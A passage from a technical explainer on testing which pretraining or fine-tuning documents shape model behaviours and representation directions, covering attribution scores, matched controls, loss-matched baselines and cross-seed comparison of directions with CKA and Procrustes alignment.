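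By contrast, neither coding data nor starting with "Okay" increased refusal. Refusal came back when Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the documents ranked highest for refusal. They tested both removal and addition, so the evidence that these documents matter is fairly strong. Goodfire's successful filter also targeted compliance with harmful requests. In both cases, the documents form a recognisable group and the rest of the data doesn't teach the behaviour. Filtering may work best under these conditions.

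Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training documents, but the model used bold text just as often as before. A reader who replied to their report tried a quick replication and found that removing bold did reduce its use, provided that the removal covered more than the coding data. The reader cautioned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways. In the replication, the mid-trained model already used bold in 69 per cent of its answers, compared with 29 per cent in the original, and a difference this large suggests that the result depends on the questions and the prompt format.

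Another reader pointed to earlier work in which a hidden preference survived the removal of every example that seemed likely to convey it. This reader guessed that the text that triggers a persona is spread throughout the data in ways people cannot recognise. One of the researchers replied that an expert on the subject of the preference might still notice a slight slant in every document. The difference matters in practice because a better judge could find a slight slant but not a signal with no readable meaning.

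The experiment used only 100 questions per behaviour, so a modest benefit from filtering would be hard to detect. The fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the developer's full version, so the results may mostly reflect the model learning to act as an assistant at all. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, so its null results do not show whether filtering earlier stages would have stopped the behaviours, or the directions behind them, from forming.

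### What does the linear datamodeling score measure?

Researchers often compare attribution methods without choosing a particular group of documents to remove. Instead, they draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_k$ of the training set, often half its size, and train a model on each. If $\tau_i$ is a method's score for document $i$, the predicted result for a subset is the sum of the scores of its documents. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual measurements:

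$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[m(A(S_1)), \dots, m(A(S_k))\big],\; \Big[\sum_{i \in S_1}\tau_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in S_k}\tau_i\Big]\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. The correlations given earlier for MAGIC and STRIDE are scores of this kind. Random differences between seeds lower the score of even a perfect method, so researchers may train several models on each subset and average the results.

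The score is a good test of a method as a whole, because it uses real retraining and no method can do well by getting only a few documents right. But it is weak evidence about any one document's predicted effect. If the documents' effects are additive and the subsets are all the same size, the score is close to the correlation between the documents' predicted and true effects, and an error on one document barely changes that correlation.

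Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents. A method predicts the effects of 999 of them perfectly, and these effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last document has no effect at all, but the method gives it a score of 5. The correlation is then

$$\frac{999}{\sqrt{999 \times (999 + 25)}} \approx 0.99$$

The correlation of 0.99 makes the method look almost perfect, even though the document it ranked highest probably had no effect. The correlation would also be 0.99 in the reverse case, where the last document had a true effect of 5 and a score of 0. The method would then have missed the most important document in the training set.

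High scores don't guarantee accurate predictions for large groups of documents either, for the same reason that random removals were a weak test of MAGIC. If a corpus contains 10,000 insulting posts, a random half of the corpus will nearly always contain between 4,800 and 5,200 of them, so the score doesn't measure how well the method predicts the effect of removing them all.

A useful method can also get a low score. If a method finds the 50 documents that matter most but does no better than chance on the other 950, its average agreement may be poor, yet a developer could still filter with it successfully. The developer would learn more from removing those 50 documents and retraining than from the score. Testing a claim about one document also requires removing it and retraining, with enough seeds to separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs. In a large corpus, that effect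 may be too small to detect.

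## Which training run should serve as the control?

Removing a document from training has side effects. The run may get shorter, other documents may move to different batches, or another text may fill the gap. A matched control has the same side effects but leaves out only the property under suspicion. The two runs should also be paired, meaning they share the seed, data order and settings. How closely a control can match depends on how the researcher changes the data.

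### What else does a data change alter?

| Change | What takes the document's place | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Fewer tokens, possibly fewer steps, and different batches from then on |
| Gradient masking | The same text, which the model no longer learns to predict | Fewer tokens to learn from in that batch |
| Replacement | Another document of the same length | Whatever the model learns from the new document |
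| Rewriting | An edited version of the document | Any quirks of the editing |
| Injection | An extra document | More tokens, or the loss of the text it displaces |

Deletion is the simplest change, but it has the most side effects. If a run trains on 64,000 examples in batches of 128, deleting 1,600 of them removes 12 or 13 of its 500 steps. Every example after the first deletion moves earlier in the run, and most end up in a batch with different examples. This matters because each step combines the gradients of the whole batch, and many developers shrink the combined gradient if it exceeds a limit. A document with a very large gradient can therefore weaken the effect of the others in its batch.

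Deletion is also rarely complete. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of a language model, used a classifier to find medical documents. At the threshold that best balanced missed documents against false alarms, 15 per cent of the medical documents would stay in the corpus. If a "toxicity-free" run still contains 15 per cent of the toxic posts, those may be enough to form the direction, so comparing that run with the full run may greatly understate the joint effect of all the toxic posts.

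Gradient masking keeps every document in its place, which is why Chen and colleagues used it in their study of attention heads. However, masked text can still serve as context for the text after it, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a model may develop representations of masked text in this way. This is a serious problem when the target is a direction. If a researcher masks an insult but not the angry reply below it, the model may still learn to represent the insult because doing so helps to predict the reply. The study's alternative is to replace the masked tokens with a placeholder, which hides them completely but leaves gaps in the text. Masking can also change the weight of the other documents. If a researcher masks ten of the 100 equally long documents in a batch and averages the loss over the remaining tokens, each remaining document counts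 for 11 per cent more.

Replacing documents keeps the number of tokens and training steps constant. Injecting documents does too if each new document displaces an old one, which was not the case in the Olmo experiment with 4chan posts.

### Why are random documents a weak control?

A random set of the same size accounts for the amount of data, but influential documents can differ from random ones in ways unrelated to the property. They may be longer or more repetitive, or have larger gradients.

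Gradient size is a particular problem because influence scores scale with it. If two documents have gradients in the same direction but one gradient is three times as large, that document's score is three times as large for every measurement. The documents that rank highest for toxicity may therefore also rank highly for verb tense. Removing them would change the model more than removing random documents, even if their toxicity made no difference.

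*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, divides each score by a measure of the size of the training sentence's gradient. This stops sentences with large gradients from dominating the ranking. The same concern applies to choosing controls, which should have gradients of similar size to those of the suspected documents. Several other characteristics also need to match:

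| Characteristic | Why a difference matters |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | A longer document usually contributes more to the loss |
| Source | Forum posts differ from encyclopedia articles in many ways besides toxicity |
| Topic | The model may learn about the topic rather than the trait |
| Position in training | The learning rate changes, and later training can weaken the effect of early documents |
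| Loss before exposure | Text that the model predicts poorly tends to cause larger updates |
| Gradient norm (the gradient's size) | A larger gradient can change many parts of the model more |
| Word overlap with the test inputs | The model may learn about particular words rather than the trait |

Matching the control posts on every property is not always right, because some properties may be part of how the posts affect the model. Insults, for example, may have a high loss because they are unexpected. Comparing insulting posts with equally surprising polite ones tests whether insults matter beyond being surprising. If the posts are not matched on loss, the comparison also includes any effect of surprise. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the researcher should choose one before training. Matching posts on loss before the model trains on them is also different from matching the finished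 models on loss, which accounts for differences in how much each model has learned.

### Assigning documents by coin flip

The best example of a paired design comes from research on detecting whether a model trained on a particular document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens. They made 7,814 pairs of documents that had the same type of source, were similar in length, and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to inject and which to hold out. Each injected document replaced part of the original data, so the total token count stayed the same. The developer's own run, with the same seed and data order, served as the control.

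For each document, the researchers measured how much more predictable it was in the new run than in the control run. They call this difference the gain. The effect of exposure is the average difference in gain between the injected document and its held-out partner:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{gain}(\text{injected}_i) - \text{gain}(\text{held out}_i)\Big]$$

The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs from arXiv, Wikipedia and StackExchange, and each injected document appeared once. The mean effect was 0.0221 nats per token (95 per cent interval 0.0212 to 0.0229), so the probability of each token rose by about 2.2 per cent on average. The injected document had the larger gain in 85 per cent of pairs.

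Without the held-out partners, the average effect of being in the training data would have looked about twice as large over all 4,832 pairs. The held-out arXiv papers, which neither run had trained on, also became more predictable, by 0.0421 nats per token, probably because the new run included many similar papers. The effect of being in the training data was only 0.0232 nats per token for arXiv papers.

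The results also show why position in training needs matching. The effect of documents injected early peaked at 0.0843 nats per token, but only about a fifth of that remained at the end of training. The effect of documents injected near the end peaked at 0.0217, and 82 per cent of it remained. The two groups looked similar by then, but a comparison at an earlier checkpoint could have given a very different result.

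This study measured loss, and its design does not carry over directly to representation geometry. Loss can be measured separately for each document, so one new run produced thousands of comparisons. A toxicity direction belongs to the whole model, so the same run would give only one new direction to compare with the control's. The pairs also test the effect of including a document, whatever it contains, whereas testing the effect of a trait requires two documents that differ mainly in that trait.

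### A post, its twin and a recipe

Suppose a researcher suspects that insulting forum posts strengthen a toxicity direction. One such post reads: "The council closed the car park again, and whoever planned it is a brainless parasite." The researcher writes a twin, which is an annoyed complaint about the same subject without the insult: "The council closed the car park again, and whoever planned it ignored the shop owners." A third text is an unrelated recipe: "Rinse the lentils, cover them with cold water, and simmer gently for about twenty minutes."

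All three have 15 words, although in practice the researcher should match tokens. One post would change a large model too little to measure, so the researcher prepares thousands of such triplets and trains three models. Each model gets one version of every text, in the same position. The researcher then measures the distance between the average activations for toxic and neutral test inputs. With invented results of 4.0 for the original posts, 3.7 for the twins and 3.0 for the unrelated texts, the contrasts are:

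| Contrast | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original minus twin | 0.3 | The insults, given this topic and style |
| Twin minus unrelated text | 0.7 | The topic and style of the complaints |
| Original minus unrelated text | 1.0 | Everything that distinguishes the posts from the unrelated texts |

If the unrelated texts were the only control, the researcher would estimate the insults' effect at more than three times its actual size. A fourth run with the posts masked would also show the effect of learning from the unrelated texts.

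To write the twins, the researcher has to define the trait. If the twin is also calmer than the original, the first contrast includes the effect of anger. If the test inputs contain the word "parasite", the original posts may affect activations for that word without affecting toxicity in general. The researcher can address this by using test inputs with different insults, or by adding a control text that uses the same words harmlessly, such as an article about parasites.

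Editing can also leave traces, since twins written by a language model may be more fluent than the originals. In part of their experiment, Banaei and colleagues injected papers converted from LaTeX files and compared them with held-out papers converted from PDFs. Scores from the control run, which had trained on neither group, separated the two with 84 per cent accuracy in pairwise comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When they scored both groups in the same format, accuracy fell to about 48 per cent. A researcher making twins can avoid a similar problem by having the same language model paraphrase the originals too, with instructions to keep the insults.

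### Swapping documents during pretraining

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a general recipe for changing pretraining data and retraining. The researcher chooses test questions that show the behaviour of interest, finds training documents that might explain it, and changes those documents. Training then restarts from a checkpoint just before the changed data, with the optimiser state preserved. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, but it cannot test the influence of data from before the checkpoint.

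They applied the recipe to facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters learned early in pretraining. To suppress learning, they replaced documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", with unrelated documents from the next stretch of data. To promote learning, they moved documents that mentioned both parts from the next stretch into the current one. In over 96 per cent of swaps, the two documents had the same number of tokens.

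Replacing documents that mentioned both parts of a fact made the models less accurate, but they still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Replacing documents that mentioned either part suppressed learning completely, but required replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. Moving documents forward helped the models learn facts earlier. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so the changes had not simply made the models better or worse overall.

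Nadkarni and colleagues also tested a closer control than random documents. It used documents that expressed the same kind of relation as the target fact, such as a country and its capital, but did not mention both parts of that fact. The effect was similar with both controls, which suggests that the models learned from mentions of the specific pair rather than from text about capitals in general. Toxicity is less specific than a single fact, so the two controls might give different results for a toxicity direction.

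A second experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, which used multiple-choice questions, shows why researchers should rerun the control. They selected questions that the model had just learned to answer correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100 per cent in that run. When they repeated that stretch of training on unchanged data, average accuracy was only 78 to 90 per cent, depending on the model and question set. Some of the original answers had been correct by luck, and even runs with identical data and starting points differed slightly because of how the hardware divided the work. If they had compared the run on changed data with the original checkpoint, they would have attributed this drop to the change in data.

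### Reweighting examples and rewriting them

Whether a ranking of training examples appears to work can depend on how the data are changed. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four open models, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 fine-tuning examples predicted to increase abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to reduce it most. They then retrained the models after deleting each set, doubling its weight or rewriting its responses, keeping the data order fixed. They also made the same changes to random sets of equal size.

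Deleting documents or giving them extra weight had inconsistent effects, which did not reliably exceed those of random selection and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as refusals had a much larger effect. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Examples predicted to increase abstention rewritten | Examples predicted to reduce it rewritten |
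|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a direction could select examples as well as influence did. They trained a probe on separate data to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, then chose the training examples furthest along its direction. Rewriting these examples to encourage answering had about the same effect as rewriting the influential ones. But rewriting them as refusals increased abstention much less, probably because many already contained refusals. In a wider comparison on the smallest model, most other selection methods had effects much closer to those of random selection than influence did. The alternatives included selecting for the highest loss or largest gradients, so gradient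 size alone probably does not explain influence's advantage.

These results support using influence to choose which examples to rewrite, but they are weak evidence that the original examples caused abstention. Rewriting an ordinary answer as a refusal removes the answer and also teaches the model to refuse, so Luo and colleagues do not treat rewriting as a test of the influence prediction. A twin meant to test a cause should remove the trait without teaching its opposite. Many of the replacement responses were a single generic sentence, so rewriting could change length and detail as well as abstention. The random sets had the same number of examples, but Luo and colleagues do not report matching them for length. Like Nadkarni and colleagues, they measured behaviour, not whether a direction had changed.

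### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a measurement that the data change should not affect. If the change is removing insulting posts, the control could be a direction that separates past from present tense. If the removal rotates the tense direction as much as the toxicity direction, it has probably disturbed the model generally. The difference vectors for the two directions should start out similar in length, because the same disturbance rotates a shorter vector more.

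Luo and colleagues used other kinds of unanswerable question in this way. They calculated influence using questions with unknown answers or false premises, and rewriting the influential examples consistently increased abstention on those questions. On questions with too little context, it did not consistently increase abstention more than rewriting random examples did. In the smallest model, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 38.7 to about 36 per cent, but rewriting random examples caused a similar drop, so the choice of examples was not the cause.

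Checkpoints from before a document is injected can serve as another negative control, because a document cannot affect a model that has not yet trained on it. Banaei and colleagues found that the difference between injected and held-out documents stayed within 0.0011 nats per token of zero up to the last checkpoint before injection. A difference between paired runs before the data change would suggest a setup mistake or hardware noise.

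A positive control is a data change known to affect the measurement. Without one, a null result is hard to interpret, as with the unchanged snake probes that Konz and colleagues reported. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either part of a fact, which served as a positive control. Accuracy fell to the baseline, showing that it could have fallen further than it did when they replaced only documents that mentioned both parts.

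A positive control for a direction is harder to find because researchers rarely know which data formed the direction. They could create one by inventing a property that appears nowhere else in the training data, such as a made-up dialect, and adding enough examples for a direction to form. This would show that the experiment can detect a new direction, but not that it can detect a small contribution to an existing one. Varying the number of examples would help show how small an effect the experiment can detect. Banaei and colleagues used this approach to measure effects on loss, injecting some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32.

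## How can a change in the direction be told apart from slower or faster learning?

Even a well-matched data change can speed up or slow down training, and directions usually become clearer as a model improves. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models for 12 concepts and found that probe performance usually rose throughout training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly steady rise in Pythia-6.9B for a probe that detects whether the surrounding text is true. Removing insulting posts might therefore weaken a toxicity direction only because the model learns everything slightly more slowly.

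A negative control, such as a tense direction, can reveal a general delay in learning. But it cannot show how much that delay alone would weaken the toxicity direction, because different directions may sharpen at different rates. The unchanged run is a better guide for this, since it passed through a similar stage of learning earlier.

### Equal steps, equal tokens and equal loss

A researcher can choose which checkpoint of the unchanged run to use as the baseline in three ways:

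- At equal steps, both models have had the same number of updates.
- At equal tokens, both have learned from the same amount of text.
- At equal held-out loss, both predict the same unseen text equally well.

Suppose each step covers a million tokens and the researcher masks a tenth of them in the changed run. After 1,000 steps, the unchanged run has learned from a billion tokens and the changed run from 900 million. An equal-step comparison uses the unchanged run's checkpoint at step 1,000, and an equal-token comparison uses the one at step 900. If the unchanged run reached the same loss at step 850 that the changed run has at step 1,000, an equal-loss comparison uses the unchanged run's checkpoint at step 850.

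In the Olmo experiment with 4chan posts, comparing the models at equal loss would have helped show whether the extra percentage point of probe accuracy came from the posts or from the larger amount of text.

The result of an equal-step comparison also depends on the step chosen. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), runs that were up to 2.079 nats apart in loss at step 128 finished at similar losses, and the attention heads that Chen and colleagues delayed or sped up reached similar final scores. Comparing runs at several points shows whether a gap lasts.

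### Building a loss-matched baseline

The changed run's final loss will rarely equal the loss of a saved checkpoint exactly. The researcher can instead take two checkpoints of the unchanged run, one with a higher loss $L_1$ and one with a lower loss $L_2$, and interpolate between their measurements $m_1$ and $m_2$. The matched baseline at loss $L$ is

$$m_{\text{base}}(L) = m_1 + \frac{L_1 - L}{L_1 - L_2}\,(m_2 - m_1)$$

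The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | Held-out loss | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged run, earlier checkpoint | 3.10 | 0.62 |
| Unchanged run, final checkpoint | 3.05 | 0.70 |
| Changed run, final checkpoint | 3.08 | 0.64 |

At equal steps, the gap is $0.70 - 0.64 = 0.06$. A loss of 3.08 is two-fifths of the way from 3.10 to 3.05, so the baseline value at that loss is $0.62 + 0.4 \times 0.08 = 0.652$. The gap at equal loss is therefore $0.652 - 0.64 = 0.012$. Slower learning could account for the other 0.048, which is 80 per cent of the original gap.

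The smaller gap is sensitive to errors in the loss. Between these two checkpoints, separability rises by 0.016 for every 0.01 that the loss falls. An error of 0.005 in the changed run's loss would move the baseline by 0.008, which is two-thirds of the gap. The researcher therefore needs to measure both runs' loss on the same large set of held-out text.

Interpolation also assumes that separability changes linearly with loss, which is a safer assumption when the checkpoints are close together. If the loss fluctuates, the unchanged run may pass 3.08 more than once, so the researcher should choose a rule in advance, such as using the first crossing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses a first-crossing rule for test accuracy because its runs dropped back below the threshold long after first passing it.

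Comparing separability requires only a number at the matched loss, but extracting a direction requires a model saved at that loss. The same study first scans each run without saving checkpoints, then repeats the run from its seed and saves the model only at the chosen steps. It checks each saved model against the original scan.

If a data change speeds up learning, the changed run may reach a lower loss than the unchanged run ever does. The researcher can then interpolate between the changed run's checkpoints to match the unchanged run's final loss instead.

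### Loss is a consequence of the data change

The data change can affect the direction directly, or it can affect the model's general progress, which then affects the direction. General progress also affects the loss. The direction may affect the loss too, because a model that represents toxicity may be better at predicting toxic text.

A paired comparison at equal steps estimates the total effect of the data change on the direction, which includes both the direct route and the route through general progress. The direct effect leaves out the route through general progress. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the distinction with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The total effect measures how well the drug works given how much aspirin patients actually take. To decide whether to encourage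 aspirin during treatment, a doctor needs to know the drug's direct effect with aspirin and without it.

An equal-loss comparison is meant to estimate the direct effect, but it equalizes the loss rather than general progress. Statisticians usually warn against this kind of adjustment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a treatment that saves more weak patients than the control does. The survivors in the treated group may then be weaker on average, so comparing only survivors can make a good treatment look bad. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that random assignment does not solve the problem.

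Two more invented runs show how matching on loss can go wrong. The unchanged run is the same as before, and a positive gap means the changed run has the weaker direction.

| Data change | Final loss | Separability | Gap at equal steps | Gap at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.08 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| Removes computer code and does not affect toxicity | 3.08 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.048 |
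| Weakens the direction, which raises the loss | 3.10 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0 |

Removing code raises the model's average loss because the model gets worse at predicting code. The matched baseline therefore comes from earlier in training, when the model had seen less toxic text, so removing code appears to strengthen the toxicity direction. In the last row, the loss is higher only because the toxicity direction is weaker. The matched baseline comes from when the unchanged model's direction was just as weak, so the comparison hides the whole effect. This could happen with induction heads, which Chen and colleagues suggest reduce the loss on a broad range of text.

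*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) describes a case in which adjusting for a consequence of the outcome is still valid for testing whether an effect is zero. The treatment must affect the adjusted variable only through the outcome. A change to the training data rarely meets this condition for the loss, because it usually affects the loss in other ways too.

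Researchers should therefore report both comparisons. A developer who plans to filter a corpus and train for a fixed number of steps needs the total effect. A researcher who wants to know whether the documents matter for toxicity specifically also needs the equal-loss result and some evidence that the direction contributes little to the loss. Pearl adds that a direct effect can depend on the level at which one holds the intermediate variable, here the loss. A graph of separability against loss for both runs would show whether the gap is similar at every loss they share.

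### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start and then lower it over the planned length of the run. In the original example, the changed run reached 3.08 at the end of its schedule, when its learning rate was low, but the unchanged run passed 3.08 while its rate was still higher. The two models could therefore differ because of the learning rate rather than the removed documents.

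Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, measured how much a learning-rate schedule can affect the loss. They trained small language models on a mixture of 20 per cent web text and 80 per cent maths and code, with the maths and code drawn from a fixed pool of 100 million tokens. With more passes over the pool, the run was longer and the learning rate fell more slowly.

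To separate the schedule from the extra training, they compared a shorter run with a checkpoint of a longer run at the step where the shorter one ended. The two models had the same seed and had trained on the same number of tokens from each source. Let $\ell_b(a)$ be the loss after $a$ passes in a run planned for $b$ passes. The difference between the final losses is then

$$\ell_b(b) - \ell_a(a) = \underbrace{\ell_b(a) - \ell_a(a)}_{\text{schedule}} + \underbrace{\ell_b(b) - \ell_b(a)}_{\text{further training}}$$

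The table gives results for a model with 50 million parameters on held-out maths and code. Negative numbers mean the longer run had a lower loss.

| Passes compared | Schedule | Further training | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | −0.139 | −0.088 | −0.227 |
| 8 and 16 | −0.034 | +0.027 | −0.007 |
| 16 and 32 | +0.002 | +0.188 | +0.190 |

Most of the difference between the four-pass and eight-pass runs was present before the longer run did any extra training. Between the eight-pass and 16-pass runs, the effects of the schedule and the extra training almost cancelled out, so comparing only the final losses would make it look as if neither mattered.

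In a separate experiment, Wang and Kanamori fixed the training length and schedule at 4 billion tokens and varied the share of maths and code. Loss on held-out maths and code was 0.978 with about 32 passes over the maths and code data, compared with 0.748 with about 16. The length of the schedule therefore cannot fully explain the harm from heavy repetition. But the runs with fewer passes also trained on more web text, so the experiment does not isolate repetition. They also measured only loss, and the schedule may affect a direction differently.

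Equal-step comparisons avoid this problem if both runs follow the same schedule. For an equal-loss comparison, the researcher could train another unchanged model on a shorter schedule that ends near the changed run's loss. This takes much of the compute of another full training run, and finding the right length may take more than one attempt. Comparing checkpoints from the middle of both runs, where the learning rates may be similar, takes less compute.

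### Which text should the loss measure?

Which of two models has the lower loss can depend on the text used to measure it. When Wang and Kanamori increased the number of passes over a Wikipedia-based pool from 32 to 48, the loss on held-out Wikipedia text rose by 0.033 while the loss on web text fell by 0.020. The choice of text would therefore determine whether the loss-matched baseline for the 48-pass run came from earlier or later in training.

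For toxicity, the researcher could match on general text or on forum posts. General text is a better measure of overall progress, but it should leave out kinds of text that the data change adds or removes, such as the code in the invented example. Matching on forum posts accounts for how well each model has learned the concept's domain, but it is more likely to hide a real effect, because a toxicity direction probably helps more with predicting forum posts than encyclopedia articles.

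Both comparisons are worth making. If the gap remains when the models predict forum posts equally well, that is stronger evidence that the data change affected the representation of toxicity in particular. If the gap disappears only when the models are matched on forum posts, the removed documents may have strengthened the direction by teaching the model about forums in general, or the matching may have removed part of the effect that the researcher wanted to measure.

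### Equal loss does not mean equal representations

Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trace such differences to representations. They trained 278 small models on statements about distances, angles and other geometric relations between cities, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned the models on a new kind of angle question, in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested them on questions that mixed the two regions.

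The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. For 266 of the seeds, Yang and Park also fine-tuned the checkpoint where the held-out loss first reached 0.960 ± 0.005, and accuracy still ranged from 8 to 45 per cent. Training two poor models to copy a good model's activations at layer 5 raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent, whereas training them to copy its outputs left them near 7 per cent. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations caused much of the difference.

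Models that reached the matched loss in fewer steps tended to be slightly more accurate, with a correlation of −0.38 between steps and accuracy. Therefore, matching on loss may not remove every difference associated with learning speed.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) matched small image classifiers on accuracy instead of loss. The networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits. In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Yet their activations differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where zero means perfect agreement.

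With 500 labelled images per digit, the average accuracy of new probes differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two training histories. As with Nabi's two Qwen checkpoints, the geometry differed but separability was nearly the same. Probe accuracy also becomes less informative near its ceiling, because representations can keep changing after it levels off, as *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) argues.

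In the original example, the remaining gap of 0.012 could be specific to the removed documents. But unchanged runs with different seeds might differ by just as much at the same loss.

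## How can directions be compared across random seeds and layers?

A researcher has to repeat the experiment with several seeds to find out whether a gap of 0.012 is larger than the usual difference between seeds. Separability is easy to compare across these models because it is one number per model. Directions are harder to compare, because models trained from different initial weights don't share a coordinate system.

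### Why the cosine between two models means little

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers for each input. In model A, a polite post has the activation (0, 0), a complaint (0, 1) and an insult (3, 0). Model B is identical except that the two numbers are swapped, along with the weights that use them, so both models give the same output for every input. But the direction from the polite post to the insult is (3, 0) in A and (0, 3) in B, so the cosine between the two directions is zero.

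Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. As Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a given number in one network's activations has no counterpart in another network's. The cosine between two random directions in a layer with $d$ numbers averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.031 for 1,024 numbers (*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026). If the toxicity directions of two separately initialised models have a cosine of 0.02, the models could represent toxicity in the same way or in completely different ways.

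Even within one model, the cosine between two vectors is an unreliable guide to their effect on behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained vectors that made a model treat a meaningless codename as a known function, such as division by four. Vectors trained for the same function with different seeds had low cosines with one another. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, vectors extracted from different datasets in one Qwen model had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

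### Paired runs start together and drift apart

Paired runs start from the same weights, so their coordinates initially match and the cosine between their directions is meaningful early in training. The cosine becomes less reliable as the runs diverge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that training can be chaotic, meaning that a small change in the data can lead to very different weights even when all randomness is fixed. Mutlu's pairs of image classifiers also started from the same weights but ended with different geometry.

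A matched control, a run that replaces the same number of unrelated documents, can show how much drift to expect. Suppose the toxicity directions in the unchanged run and the run without insults have a cosine of 0.70. If the control's direction has a cosine of 0.72 with the unchanged run's, removing the insults turned the direction hardly more than replacing unrelated documents did. If the control's cosine is 0.95, removing the insults is a much better explanation for the change.

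### Measurements that do not need shared coordinates

The raw cosine has four main alternatives. The simplest is to fit a new probe in each model and compare accuracy on held-out inputs. This works for any pair of models, and some evidence links separability to the direction itself. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of separation correlated strongly with how well steering worked, even after controlling for layer. In a synthetic test with a known true direction, better separation also went with a more accurate estimate of that direction. But a new probe's accuracy can stay the same when the direction rotates, as happened with Nabi's two Qwen checkpoints.

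In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher runs the same inputs through both models, calculates the distance between every pair of inputs within each model, and correlates the two lists of distances. In the example above, the distances are 1, 3 and 3.16 in both models, so the correlation is perfect.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model, after subtracting the average activation, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same quantity in the other model. Linear CKA is

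$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine between two tables of relationships rather than between two directions. Rotating either model's activations does not change this cosine. A value of 1 means the inputs have the same arrangement in both models, apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

The fourth method, orthogonal Procrustes, aligns the models before comparing directions. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' activations for the same inputs. The researcher finds the matrix $Q$ that minimises

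$$\|XQ - Y\|_F$$

where $Q$ may rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Multiplying model A's direction by $Q$ expresses it in model B's coordinates, where the cosine makes sense. In the example, $Q$ swaps the two numbers and the cosine rises from 0 to 1.

There is good evidence that alignment of this kind can carry a direction from one model to another. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) used it to translate concepts learned in one model into steering vectors for a Llama model. The translated vectors had much of the effect of vectors extracted directly from Llama.

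However, a rotation can turn any single direction into any other. If the researcher fits the rotation $Q$ on the toxic and neutral inputs that define the direction, the alignment may produce the agreement it is supposed to test. The researcher can avoid this by fitting $Q$ on unrelated text and then applying it to the toxicity direction.

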